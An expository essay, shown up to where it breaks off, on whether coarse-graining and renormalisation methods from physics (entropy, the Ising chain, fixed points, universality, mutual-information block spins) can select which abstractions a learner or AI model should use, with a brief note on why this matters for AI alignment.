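# Can coarse-graining methods from physics tell an agent or model which abstractions to use?

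## What is an abstraction, and what would a theory of choosing one have to do?

Coarse-graining means describing a system in less detail by treating many of its detailed states as the same. Physicists do this routinely, and in some cases they understand why a few numbers can predict the behaviour of matter that contains more particles than anyone could list. Their best-developed method, renormalisation, coarse-grains repeatedly and tracks how the description changes at each step. People do something similar when they think about trees and bottles instead of molecules, and trained neural networks seem to as well. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, hope to turn the physics into a general theory of which concepts a mind or a model should use.

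### Microstates, partitions and variables

A container of gas holds about 10^23 particles. Describing it completely at one instant takes three position coordinates and three velocity components for each particle, or about 6 × 10^23 numbers. An engineer uses only three: temperature, pressure and volume. Temperature is proportional to the particles' mean squared speed, and for N particles it fluctuates by a fraction of about 1/√N (Rizi, 2025, *What is emergence, after all?*). That fraction is ten per cent for 100 particles, so "the temperature" is only loosely defined, but it falls to about three parts in a trillion for 10^23.

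The gas's microstate is the complete list of its particles' positions and velocities. A coarse-graining sorts the microstates into groups and keeps only which group the system is in. The groups, called blocks, form a partition, meaning that every microstate is in exactly one block. Any variable that can be computed from the microstate defines a partition, in which two microstates share a block if the variable has the same value for both. "20 °C" then names a block that contains an enormous number of microstates. An abstraction is one or a few such variables that an agent or model uses to predict or act.

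The same goes for everyday objects. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives the example of a water bottle in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bottle contains about a mole of particles (6 × 10^23), but because it is solid, six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation. A hinged lid adds a few more.

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, uses a much smaller system of two bits, which has four microstates (00, 01, 10 and 11). The first bit, taken as a variable, divides them into the blocks {00, 01} and {10, 11}. The second bit gives {00, 10} and {01, 11}. Keeping both bits distinguishes all four microstates and so discards nothing. A less obvious variable, whether the two bits match, gives {00, 11} and {01, 10}. It also divides the set in half, but neither bit alone determines its value.

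One partition is finer than another if it makes every distinction the other makes and some more. The partition that keeps both bits is finer than the one that keeps only the first. The partition that keeps only the first bit and the one that keeps only the second are incomparable, since each makes a distinction that the other lacks.

### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

Comparing partitions calls for a measure of how much each one keeps. The usual choice is entropy. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

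$$H[X] = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

and its unit is the bit. It gives the smallest number of yes-or-no distinctions that someone needs, on average, to specify the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two fair coins have 2 bits, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, because its result is seldom a surprise. Now suppose that someone flips two fair coins and writes down only the number of heads. That is a coarse-graining, which merges heads-tails with tails-heads. The count is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its entropy is 1.5 bits, so the coarse-graining has thrown away half a bit.

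Describing a gas by its large-scale variables discards far more information. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of particles, where the only large-scale variable still free to fluctuate is the internal energy. They put the internal energy's entropy at 33.3 bits and the microstate's at 6.6 × 10^20 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, on average:

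$$I[X;Y] = H[X] + H[Y] - H[X,Y]$$

Here $H[X,Y]$ is the entropy of the pair. The first of the two coins has 1 bit of entropy, and the number of heads has 1.5 bits. Together they fix both coins, so the pair has 2 bits, and the mutual information is 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 bits. Equivalently, seeing the first coin reduces the uncertainty in the number of heads from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, because it leaves only two equally likely values. In the argon, the energy now and the energy a millisecond later share 28.9 of their 33.3 bits, by Shalizi and Moore's figures, so the present energy alone predicts the next value very well.

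Two variables are independent if their mutual information is zero. They are conditionally independent given a third variable $Z$ if they become independent once $Z$ is known, that is, if $P(x,y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$. For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it twice. The first flip is heads with probability 0.5. If it comes up heads, the coin is probably the heads-heavy one, and the chance of heads on the second flip rises to 0.82. The mutual information between the two flips is about 0.32 bits. Once someone knows which coin it is, the first flip doesn't help them predict the second, and the mutual information drops to zero, so the flips are conditionally independent given the identity of the coin.

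*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) applies the same idea to many rolls of a die whose bias nobody knows. The bias is a latent variable, an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Much of the theory of abstraction is about which latent variables explain the observations in this way, and whether there is more than one way to do it.

### How many choices there are

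A theory of abstraction has to single out one partition, or a few, from a great many. The number of partitions of n microstates is the nth Bell number, which is 15 for four microstates, 115,975 for ten and about 52 trillion for twenty (Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *Bell or exponential numbers*). Of the 15 partitions of four microstates, one lumps everything together, one keeps everything apart, seven have two blocks and six have three. Only three of the seven two-block partitions split the microstates evenly, and those are the variables from the two-bit example: the first bit, the second bit, and whether they match.

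The two simplest rules for choosing an abstraction fail. Keeping whatever predicts best means keeping the microstate itself, since no coarse-graining of it can predict better. One could instead choose the variable whose own future is easiest to predict, but that would be the partition with a single block. As Shalizi and Moore point out, one can always correctly predict that the system will stay in that block. A useful rule has to choose something between the microstate and the single block.

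Physicists mostly have good practice rather than a rule for choosing an abstraction. Shalizi and Moore describe several levels at which one can treat a fluid: bulk averages over the whole fluid, local densities from place to place, and, below that, the distribution of single molecules over position and velocity. The first two levels both have well-tested theories for many systems, and nothing in the fluid forces a physicist to pick one of them. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) grants that different physicists may choose different large-scale variables and different resolutions for them, but defends the resulting entropy as an objective answer to a question that happens to interest humans. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) is more critical of two standard justifications for coarse-graining, that human observation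 has limits and that there is an objective divide between small and large scales. Even if both are right, neither explains why it is good to coarse-grain position and momentum but bad to coarse-grain energy.

Living learners do choose abstractions, though. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A rule that sorts images into "apple" and "not apple" is a partition with two blocks, and he puts the number of such rules for a one-megabyte image at 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000. (A megabyte is eight million bits, so this is an underestimate.) A learner would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right rule by elimination, so babies must start with a strong bias towards certain groupings. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't explain where the bias comes from. The bias could reflect the structure of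 the world, in which case other kinds of mind might share it, or it could be peculiar to human brains.

Whether different kinds of mind arrive at the same abstractions matters a great deal to alignment researchers. People give instructions in human concepts, and the things they value are mostly abstractions too. Wentworth mentions trees and windows, as opposed to fluctuations of quantum fields. An instruction not to damage someone's property can guide a model only if the model has variables that correspond, at least roughly, to damage and to property. Similarly, a researcher who searches a network's internal activity for signs of deception will find nothing useful if no variable there matches what people mean by the word. Wentworth and Lorell therefore start by asking when translation between human and AI concepts is possible at all. If many kinds of mind are bound to arrive at the same variables,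 then instructions and checks can refer to variables the model has. If not, a model could behave well in every test and still represent the world in terms that nobody can read.

### Three meanings of "should use"

"Which abstractions should a learner use?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

The question can be about which abstractions learners will tend to use. Most people understand the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by Wentworth, in this way. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay by a critic, also reads it as an expectation that a wide variety of systems will converge. On this reading the answer is empirical, and it may depend on the training data and the learner's design as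 well as on the world.

The question can also be about what a learner must keep to predict well, and then it has a mathematical answer. Palessandro gives the basic argument. If two microstates lead to different values of the thing being predicted, any description sufficient for the prediction must distinguish them. Distinguishing microstates that always lead to the same value adds nothing to the prediction. This argument sets the minimum a learner must keep, but the learner can keep more.

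It can also be a question about what an agent ought to keep track of, given its goals. Suppose a network looks at photographs of dice and has to report whether each roll is odd or even. It must keep that distinction, and it may well keep the exact number of spots too, since counting them is an obvious way to get the answer. Now suppose its owner uses the network to bet on sixes. An even roll is a six only one time in three, so "even" is a poor variable for this goal, and the network ought to have kept the number. The change of goal changed which variable the network should keep, even though the dice and the mathematics of predicting odd and even stayed the same.

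### Four requirements

A theory that answered any of these questions, and that alignment researchers could rely on, would have to meet four requirements.

A theory of choosing an abstraction has to select the variables without anyone supplying them. It may start from the microstates and the laws or probabilities that govern them. If it also needs a list of the quantities that matter, then whoever wrote the list has done the choosing. Theories can meet this requirement to different degrees. Palessandro's construction takes an observable and a stretch of time, and puts two microstates into the same block exactly when they produce the same sequence of values for that observable. This rule is precise and leaves only the choice of observable to personal judgment. Shalizi and Moore likewise begin with what an observer can measure and wants to predict, and use the system's dynamics to determine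 the rest.

The choice also has to be unique up to relabelling, so a theory must not let two different partitions pass its test equally well. Different labels for the same partition, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, are harmless. Shalizi and Moore give a less obvious example: for an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume give the same partition as temperature and entropy. Wentworth and Lorell trace the worry about uniqueness to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same predictions but have quite different internal structures, so agreement in prediction doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell prove a uniqueness result for variables they call natural latents, which make parts of the world independent of one another and can be read off from each part alone.

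The theory should also tolerate approximation. Hardly anything outside mathematics is exactly independent of anything else, and a real learner has finite data. Someone who knows only that the coin from the bag lands heads between 85% and 95% of the time will still learn a little about the second flip from the first. A theorem that holds under perfect independence but fails when a thousandth of a bit of mutual information remains doesn't apply to coins, gases or neural networks. Small errors in the assumptions should lead to small errors in the conclusion, preferably with a bound. Wentworth and Lorell carry an explicit error term through their theorems for this purpose.

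Finally, the theory must be testable on a real learner, and able to fail the test. Good performance is not enough of a test. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth observes that a system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, with internal activity that looks like pure noise, and still behave optimally. Its behavior would not distinguish it from a system that used sensible variables throughout. A tester therefore has to examine the internal activity, using a rule fixed in advance for when a pattern counts as the variable that the theory picked out.

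## How does renormalisation separate what matters from what does not?

Each round of renormalisation coarse-grains the description of a system and then rescales it, changing the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one. Physicists track how the description's parameters change over many rounds to work out which details of the system affect its large-scale behaviour. For a row of tiny magnets, they can do all of this exactly with fairly simple algebra.

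### A chain of spins

Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising proposed the Ising model in the 1920s as a simplified picture of a magnet. It consists of sites on a line or grid, each with a spin that is either +1 ("up") or −1 ("down"). There are 2^N microstates for N spins. Neighbouring spins have a lower energy when they agree, and microstates with lower energy are more probable. For a chain with no magnetic field, the probability of a microstate is

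$$P(\sigma) \propto \exp\Big(K\sum_i \sigma_i\sigma_{i+1}\Big)$$

The coupling $K$ is the interaction strength divided by the temperature, in suitable units. If $K$ is zero, the spins are independent. At $K = 1$ two neighbours agree 88% of the time, and at larger values the chain has long runs of identical spins.

MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the exact result of dropping every second spin, which physicists call decimation. To get the probabilities of the spins that remain, one adds up the probabilities for both values of each dropped spin. Suppose that $s$ is the dropped spin between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_3$. Adding up the factors that contain $s$ gives

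$$\sum_{s=\pm 1} e^{Ks(\sigma_1+\sigma_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(\sigma_1+\sigma_3)\big)$$

This equals 2 cosh 2K if the two surviving spins agree, and 2 if they differ. An ordinary Ising interaction between them, $A e^{K'\sigma_1\sigma_3}$, also has one value for agreement and another for disagreement, so the two expressions match if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$. A tidier way to write the same rule is

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2$$

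The surviving spins therefore form another Ising chain with a different coupling. They sit two sites apart, and the rescaling step makes that distance the new unit of length. Then one can drop every second spin again. Starting from $K = 1$, the first four rounds go like this:

| Rounds | New spacing, in original sites | K | Neighbours agree | Correlation length, in new spacings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
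| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 51% | 0.2 |

The chain stays the same, and only the spacing at which we describe it changes. Adjacent spins strongly influence each other, but spins sixteen sites apart are almost independent. This is because the average product of two spins n sites apart is $(\tanh K)^n$, which students derive in a problem sheet from TU Dresden. Doubling the distance squares this number, which is also what the decimation rule does.

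The average product falls off with distance as $e^{-n/\xi}$, where the correlation length $\xi$ is roughly the distance over which one spin still carries information about another. At $K = 1$, $\xi$ is 3.7 sites. Each round of decimation doubles the unit of length, so the numerical value of $\xi$ halves while the physical distance stays the same.

### Fixed points, and what grows or shrinks near them

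The chain has two fixed points, which are values of $K$ that decimation leaves unchanged. At zero the spins are independent, and at infinity they all agree. Near zero the new coupling is about $K^2$, so a small coupling quickly becomes tiny. At large $K$ each round subtracts only about 0.35. A very cold chain with $K = 10$ has a correlation length of about 240 million sites, and its coupling takes 26 rounds to fall to about 1. The coupling then drops to nearly zero within a few more rounds, as in the table. Every finite coupling ends up at zero, so the one-dimensional chain is always disordered at large enough scales.

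Most descriptions have several couplings, which affect one another as the coarse-graining proceeds. Close to a fixed point the rule simplifies, because small deviations from the fixed point transform linearly. One can then find combinations of the couplings that each change independently of the rest. If a round multiplies the unit of length by $b$, it takes such a combination $u$ to

$$u' = b^{y}u$$

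where the exponent $y$ depends on the fixed point and on the combination. If $y$ is above zero, the deviation grows, and physicists call it relevant. If $y$ is below zero, the deviation shrinks and is irrelevant. A deviation with $y = 0$ is marginal, and a linear calculation can't settle whether it eventually grows or shrinks. Even modest exponents have large effects over several rounds. With $b = 2$, ten rounds multiply a deviation with $y = 1$ by 1,024 and one with $y = -1$ by less than a thousandth.

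Adding a magnetic field $h$, which makes up-spins more likely than down-spins, gives the chain an example of each case. Near the fixed point at infinite $K$, the MIT notes find that each round doubles $h$ and multiplies $e^{-K}$ by √2, so both are relevant, with exponents of 1 and ½. The field doubles because two spins that nearly always agree respond to it like one spin of twice the size. Near $K = 0$ the coupling is irrelevant, because each round roughly squares it, and squaring a small number shrinks it faster than any fixed factor would. The field is marginal there. If the spins are independent, dropping one does not affect the rest, so $h$ stays the same and every value of $h$ is a fixed point.

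Whether a coupling is relevant therefore depends on the fixed point. In the spin chain, the interaction between neighbouring spins shrinks under coarse-graining near the fixed point where spins don't interact. Near the fixed point where all spins agree, any departure from perfect agreement grows.

### Why different materials behave alike

In two or three dimensions the Ising model has a further fixed point at a finite coupling. Most of the spins line up below a critical temperature but not above it. At the critical temperature, patches of agreeing spins occur at every size, and the correlation length is infinite. The lecture notes *The Renormalisation Group* explain that the correlation length at any fixed point must be zero or infinite, because rescaling divides it by a number greater than one, yet a fixed point is unchanged by rescaling.

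The calculation also gets harder. Lecture notes from SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, show that summing out alternate spins on a square grid creates new interactions. Each dropped spin has four neighbours, and the sum over its two values depends on whether all four agree, three agree or they split evenly. One coupling between pairs can't reproduce three different values, so the new description needs couplings between spins on the diagonal and a coupling among all four. The next round creates more. Physicists therefore use a space with one axis for every possible coupling. Repeated renormalisation moves a description along a path through this space, which they usually have to approximate.

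Almost all directions in this space are irrelevant at a typical critical fixed point. In *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, the philosopher Franklin (2018) cites the general finding that only two are relevant for transitions of this type. For a magnet, these are the temperature and the magnetic field. Two materials with different molecules start at different places. If an experimenter sets these two quantities to their critical values, the remaining differences shrink and both descriptions approach the same fixed point.

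This gives quantitative predictions. Suppose that the temperature is slightly off its critical value, by a fraction $t$. Each round multiplies $t$ by $b^y$ and divides the correlation length by $b$. After enough rounds the deviation is about 1 and the correlation length is about one new spacing. The number of rounds needed is the $n$ for which $b^{ny}t \approx 1$, so the original correlation length was about $b^n$, or

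$$\xi \sim t^{-1/y}$$

The power in this formula, called a critical exponent, depends only on the fixed point. For the three-dimensional Ising model it is about 0.63, so halving the distance from the critical temperature lengthens the correlations by about 55%. Franklin's main example of universality is that magnets whose spins point along a single axis have the same critical exponents as fluids at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. The two behave quite differently away from their critical points.

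The field-theoretic version of the method shows how an infinite list of possible details reduces to a few. Physicists replace the individual spins with a smooth field φ, the average spin in a small region around each point. The energy can contain φ², φ⁴, φ⁶ and so on, each with its own coupling. Near the simplest fixed point, where φ has no interactions, the criterion that Franklin quotes gives the term $\varphi^p$ an exponent of $y = p - d(p-2)/2$ in $d$ dimensions. In three dimensions this is 2 for φ², 1 for φ⁴, 0 for φ⁶ and −1 for φ⁸, and it keeps falling. More careful calculations suggest that φ⁶ fades too. Leaving out every higher power therefore introduces an error that shrinks at a known rate at larger scales, which is the tolerance of approximation that a theory of abstraction needs.

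### The same calculation without physics

The method also works outside physics, on any random quantity, such as the size of an insurance claim. One step adds up $b$ independent copies of the quantity and divides the total by $\sqrt{b}$. The addition is a coarse-graining because it replaces $b$ numbers with one, and the division is a rescaling.

The useful parameters here are the cumulants, a series of numbers that describe the shape of a probability distribution. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth depends on how heavy its tails are. Cumulants of independent quantities add, so the k-th cumulant of the total is $b$ times the original one. Dividing the total by √b then divides its k-th cumulant by $b^{k/2}$. Together these give

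$$\kappa_k' = b^{\,1-k/2}\,\kappa_k$$

In *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025) train small neural networks to learn the transformation for $b = 2$ from samples. The rule has the same form as before, with $y = 1 - k/2$. The mean is relevant, with an exponent of ½. The variance is marginal and in this case stays exactly the same. The third cumulant has an exponent of −½ and the fourth −1, so both shrink, as do all higher cumulants.

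Suppose the claims follow an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. Its skewness, the third cumulant divided by the variance to the power 3/2, is 2. After ten doublings, which combine 1,024 claims, the skewness is 0.06. Rolls of a fair die start from a different distribution, flat and symmetric, but their totals approach the same bell curve. This is the central limit theorem, a case of universality. The bell curves, or Gaussian distributions, are the fixed points, one for each variance. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* derives the theorem by writing the starting distribution as a deformed Gaussian and showing that the deformation shrinks exponentially with each round.

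Each doubling multiplies the mean by √2, so unless the mean is exactly zero, it eventually dominates everything else. Temperature plays a similar role in a magnet. Statisticians subtract the mean at the start, much as an experimenter tunes a magnet to its critical temperature.

The result depends on the choice to divide by √b. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) covers the case of adding two copies and dividing by an arbitrary number $a$. The variance of the result is $2/a^2$ times the original. With $a = \sqrt{2}$, the variance stays the same and the limit is Gaussian. With $a = 2$, which is an ordinary average, the spread vanishes and only the mean is left. In renormalisation terms, the mean has become marginal and the variance irrelevant. An insurer setting a premium wants the average claim, and can ignore the spread if there are enough customers. To decide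 how much money to hold in reserve, the same insurer needs to calculate the spread. Which rescaling is useful therefore depends on the insurer's purpose, even though the claims are the same.

Independence also matters. Near a critical point, distant spins still influence one another, and fluctuations in their total grow faster than the square root of the number of spins. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) describes a model in which one must divide the total by a different power of that number to get a well-defined limit, and the limiting distribution is no longer Gaussian.

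### Couplings are not variables

Each quantity that grew or shrank in these examples ($K$, $h$ or a cumulant) was a parameter, which describes how probable the various microstates are. Renormalisation classifies these parameters, but an agent choosing an abstraction has to choose a variable. A variable is something that someone can compute from the system's actual microstate, such as the number of up-spins in a block or the total of this year's claims.

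The variables that renormalisation discards can be the ones an agent needs most. In the chain with $K = 1$, the coupling flows to zero, so it has no effect on the chain's large-scale behaviour. But if an agent has to guess the value of one spin, that spin's two neighbours are the best variables it could have, because when both are up, the spin is up with a probability of 98%. Decimation discards both neighbours of every spin it keeps. A physicist who calls a coupling irrelevant means that a slightly different value would give the same large-scale behaviour, so an agent may still need the spins that the coupling connects.

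Couplings are partly linked to variables, because each coupling multiplies some function of the microstate. The field $h$ multiplies the sum of all the spins, and $K$ multiplies the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. If a coupling is relevant, the function it multiplies may be worth keeping. The link is closer in the field-theoretic version, which, as Franklin notes, applies the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" to functions of the field rather than to numbers. On this reading, renormalisation does pick out variables, such as the total magnetisation.

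But someone has to choose the field φ before the calculation starts. Physicists build it from an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of a phase transition and nonzero on the other. For magnets it is the magnetisation, and for fluids it is based on the density. There is no general way to find the order parameter, and *Universality caused* (Sullivan, 2019) quotes a standard textbook's advice that "one has to consider each new physical system afresh".

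The central limit theorem has the same limitation. It identifies which features of a distribution affect the sum of many copies, but not whether the sum is the right quantity to study. An engineer designing a flood wall cares about the highest water level in a century, not the sum of the daily levels. The shape of the distribution's tail still affects that maximum, however many days the engineer includes.

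### What the physicist supplies

The order parameter is one of several inputs that a physicist supplies to the calculation. Another is the block rule, which determines what replaces each group of spins. According to the MIT notes, many rules leave the large-scale physics intact, and the choice among them depends on how simple the resulting calculation is. The notes first consider replacing each pair of spins with its average, but the average has three possible values, so the result is no longer an Ising model. Letting the first spin of each pair break ties solves this problem. It amounts to dropping the second spin, which is called decimation.

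A different rule can give a very different result. Suppose we replace each pair with +1 if its two spins match and −1 if they don't. In a chain with no magnetic field, each pair matches or not independently of the others. If the original coupling was 1, the new chain has a coupling of exactly zero and a magnetic field of 1, which makes each new spin +1 with a probability of 88%. Decimation gives a coupling of 0.66 and no field. Both rules halve the number of spins, and both calculations are exact. Most physicists would reject the matching rule because they care about magnetisation, and the rule can't distinguish a block of up-spins from a block of down-spins. That is a good reason, but it depends on what physicists want to know about the chain.

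The choice of blocking rule matters much less for critical exponents. Franklin remarks that almost any rule would work as well as the standard one, and physicists value the exponents partly because they don't depend on such choices. Renormalisation therefore comes close to meeting the uniqueness requirement for exponents, but it leaves many candidates for the variables themselves. Some researchers try to choose among these candidates by learning the blocking rule from data.

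The physicist also supplies a notion of distance. "Every second spin" makes sense only if the spins come in order, and a block is a group of sites that are close together. If the spins were shuffled and the list of neighbours lost, the recipe could not be applied until someone recovered the ordering. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, point out that any renormalisation scheme needs a chosen notion of resolution, a cutoff below which details are ignored, and some idea of which parts are near each other. Distance or energy usually provides these in physics, but Greenspan and colleagues want to apply the method to neural networks, where nothing equally obvious is available.

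Rescaling involves conventions too. In the field-theoretic recipe in *The Renormalisation Group*, one changes the units of length and then the units of φ, so that one particular term in the energy always has a coefficient of ½. Without such a convention, one couldn't compare couplings between rounds, because a change of units would look like a change in the physics.

Finally, someone has to decide which large-scale quantities the coarse description must preserve. Decimation preserves the partition function, the sum of the unnormalised probabilities of all the microstates, from which physicists calculate the heat capacity and other bulk properties. The field-theoretic version starts from the assumption that one cares only about long distances. This decision is easy for a physicist studying a bar magnet, and the predictions that follow agree closely with measured exponents. Once someone has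 supplied the blocks, the distances and the quantities to preserve, renormalisation sorts everything else very well. But because it needs these choices, it does not meet the first requirement, that a theory should select the variables without anyone supplying them.

### Does the method explain universality?

Philosophers of physics have asked how much of universality these calculations explain. Franklin distinguishes between explaining why one magnet has certain critical exponents and explaining why many different materials share them. He compares the second problem to that of a traveller who finds that the youngest child in every house in a foreign country sleeps with their head lower than their feet. Each family gives its own reason, such as helping the child grow taller or keeping the child's head cool. After hearing every answer, the traveller still doesn't know why all the families do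 it.

Franklin argues that real-space renormalisation, the version that works directly on blocks of spins, can't explain why a fluid behaves like a magnet. The method starts from an Ising-type model, which physicists designed for magnets. They can use it to show that some details of the model don't affect its exponents, but not that a fluid, whose molecules can vary in many more ways, approaches the same fixed point. Anyone who applies the result to the fluid has to assume the shared behaviour that needs explaining.

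Franklin thinks the field-theoretic version succeeds. Its formula for the energy applies to any system whose order parameter is a single number at each point and whose energy stays the same when that number changes sign. Every further term that could distinguish one such system from another is irrelevant near the critical point. He admits that this version also has a gap, because for most materials nobody knows how to write down the terms that represent their particular molecules, so nobody can trace each material's path to the fixed point. He relies instead on a general argument that any such terms would fade.

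One defence of the real-space version is that physicists can also use the Ising model to describe a fluid. They treat each site as a small cell that is either occupied by a molecule or empty, with "occupied" standing for up, and the equations stay the same. Franklin answers that this "lattice gas" is a crude picture of a fluid, that the translation doesn't come from renormalisation, and that it doesn't extend to the other materials that share exponents. He also cites Paul Mainwood's earlier objection that real-space calculations yield universality only if one uses the same transformation for every system in the class, and that this choice is up to the physicist.

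Physicists tend to be less troubled. *The Renormalisation Group* calls the two versions "ultimately equivalent". Their results for a single model may well be equivalent, but Franklin asks whether that model represents the other materials at all. He doesn't rule out that someone could supply the missing real-space calculations. His distinction is useful beyond physics, because showing that one learner can ignore certain details does not show that different learners will share an abstraction.

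Philosophers also disagree about the role of infinity. A critical fixed point requires an infinite correlation length, which no finite magnet can have. Some, including Robert Batterman and Margaret Morrison, conclude that the explanation of universality can't be reduced to facts about finite collections of atoms. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, accept for the sake of argument that the explanation needs fixed points, but treat them as mathematical instruments. In their view, the calculation explains universality by showing what universality depends on, and one can accept that without believing in infinite magnets. Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, likewise argues that lower-level facts can explain the crucial assumption that a critical system looks the same at every scale. On these accounts, the method can be used on real magnets even though they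 are finite.

### Ruetsche's objection to the rescaling step

Ruetsche's *A Problem of Scale* questions a more specific assumption, mainly in particle physics. The Standard Model, which describes the known particles and most of their interactions, belongs to a small class of theories called renormalisable. Naive calculations in these theories give infinite answers, but physicists can remove the infinities using a finite number of measurements. Most conceivable theories don't have this property. According to the usual explanation, it took little luck for the world to be described by one that does, because the interactions that would spoil renormalisability fade at the lower energies where physicists can run experiments, whatever the laws are at extremely high energies.

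The fading comes from a short calculation. Let Λ be the highest energy that a description covers, which physicists lower as they coarse-grain, and let Λ₀ be its starting value. Interactions differ in their units, which a number $d$ keeps track of. Those with $d$ above 4 are the non-renormalisable ones. To compare their couplings, physicists make each coupling $g$ a pure number by multiplying it by a power of Λ:

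$$\tilde g = \Lambda^{d-4} g$$

If $g$ hardly changes as Λ falls, $\tilde g$ is multiplied by $(\Lambda/\Lambda_0)^{d-4}$. For $d = 6$, reducing the energy a thousandfold makes $\tilde g$ a million times smaller. Joseph Polchinski showed in 1984 that the more complicated corrections don't overturn this result.

Ruetsche asks why the multiplier should contain the falling Λ. Multiplying by a power of the fixed energy Λ₀ would also turn $g$ into a pure number, and then the coupling wouldn't shrink. She traces the shrinking to the rescaling step, in which physicists stretch the low-energy description until it covers the original range of energies. She accepts that this step is useful for critical phenomena, because physicists find a fixed point by comparing two descriptions over the same range. She doubts that it belongs in an explanation of low-energy physics, where nobody wants to use the coarse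 description to predict what happens at high energies. Her criticism therefore doesn't apply to the explanation of universality in magnets. She adds that the usual explanation may prove too much, since some very successful low-energy theories, such as Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive beta decay, are not renormalisable.

A defender can reply that the suppression appears in the predictions under any convention for the coupling. For $d = 6$, an interaction with coupling $g$ contributes roughly $gE^2$ to what an experiment at energy $E$ measures. If $g$ is about $1/\Lambda_0^2$, as expected if the interaction had ordinary strength at the highest energies, the contribution is about $(E/\Lambda_0)^2$. At a thousandth of the highest energy, this is one part in a million, even if the coupling in units of $\Lambda_0$ has stayed the same. Beta decay fits this picture reasonably well. Fermi's interaction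 is very weak at low energies, and physicists notice it because no stronger interaction produces the same decays.

Sums of random quantities illustrate both sides of the argument. If one adds up $b$ copies without dividing by anything, every cumulant grows by a factor of $b$, so Ruetsche is right that rescaling can be what makes a parameter shrink. But the skewness is a ratio in which the units cancel, and it falls by a factor of √b whether one divides the total by √b, by $b$ or not at all. Defenders of the standard explanation should therefore base it on such ratios, or on predictions for experiments, rather than on the couplings alone. That defence works only if they specify which experiments count, which in particle physics are those at energies far below Λ₀.

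## Can the variables worth keeping be computed from data?

Physicists reject the matching rule for the spin chain because they already know they care about magnetisation. *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) proposes a criterion that doesn't require choosing magnetisation or any other quantity in advance. For each block of spins, it selects the variable that carries the most information about distant parts of the system. The paper also gives an algorithm, the real-space mutual information method, that learns such a variable from samples of the system.

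### A block, a buffer and an environment

The method starts by dividing the system into three parts. The block $V$ is a small group of neighbouring spins, such as a 2×2 square. A buffer several sites wide surrounds the block, and everything beyond the buffer is the environment $E$. The algorithm computes a variable $h$ from the spins in the block and adjusts the rule for computing it to achieve

$$\max_{p(h\mid V)} I[h;E]$$

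The variable $h$ can take only a few values, usually two or four. Without that limit, the best $h$ would be a copy of the whole block. After training, the algorithm applies the rule to every block to produce a smaller system, and it can then repeat the procedure on samples of that system.

The spin chain from the last section is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that $K = 1$, each block has two spins, and the buffer is one spin on either side. Different choices of $h$ then carry the following amounts of information about the environment:

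| What $h$ records | Information about the environment, in bits |
|---|---|
| Both spins | 0.469 |
| The sum of the spins (three values) | 0.417 |
| The first spin | 0.356 |
| The second spin | 0.356 |
| Whether both are up | 0.355 |
| The majority, with ties broken at random | 0.347 |
| Whether the spins match | 0.035 |

If $h$ has two values, decimation scores best and the matching rule does ten times worse, so the criterion gives the answer that physicists wanted. But it doesn't fully meet the uniqueness requirement, because keeping the first spin and keeping the second spin are different partitions with exactly the same score. This tie hardly matters to a physicist, since the two rules are mirror images.

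The buffer excludes short-range correlations. Suppose a spin in the block nearly always agrees with a partner just outside it, and neither interacts with anything else. Without a buffer, this spin would carry almost one bit of information about the environment, more than anything in the table, even though it is useless for predicting anything farther away. With a buffer, the partner is no longer part of the environment, so the spin carries no information about it.

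The width of the buffer therefore sets the length scale. If the chain has seven buffer spins on each side instead of one, the first spin's score drops from 0.356 bits to about 0.015.

### Recovering the block spins of a magnet

Koch-Janusz and Ringel tested the method on the two-dimensional Ising model. They simulated a 128×128 grid at several temperatures near the critical temperature and took 5,000 samples at each. Their algorithm used three small neural networks. One learned the joint distribution of block and environment, another learned the distribution of the block alone, and the third computed $h$ and was trained using the mutual information estimated from the other two.

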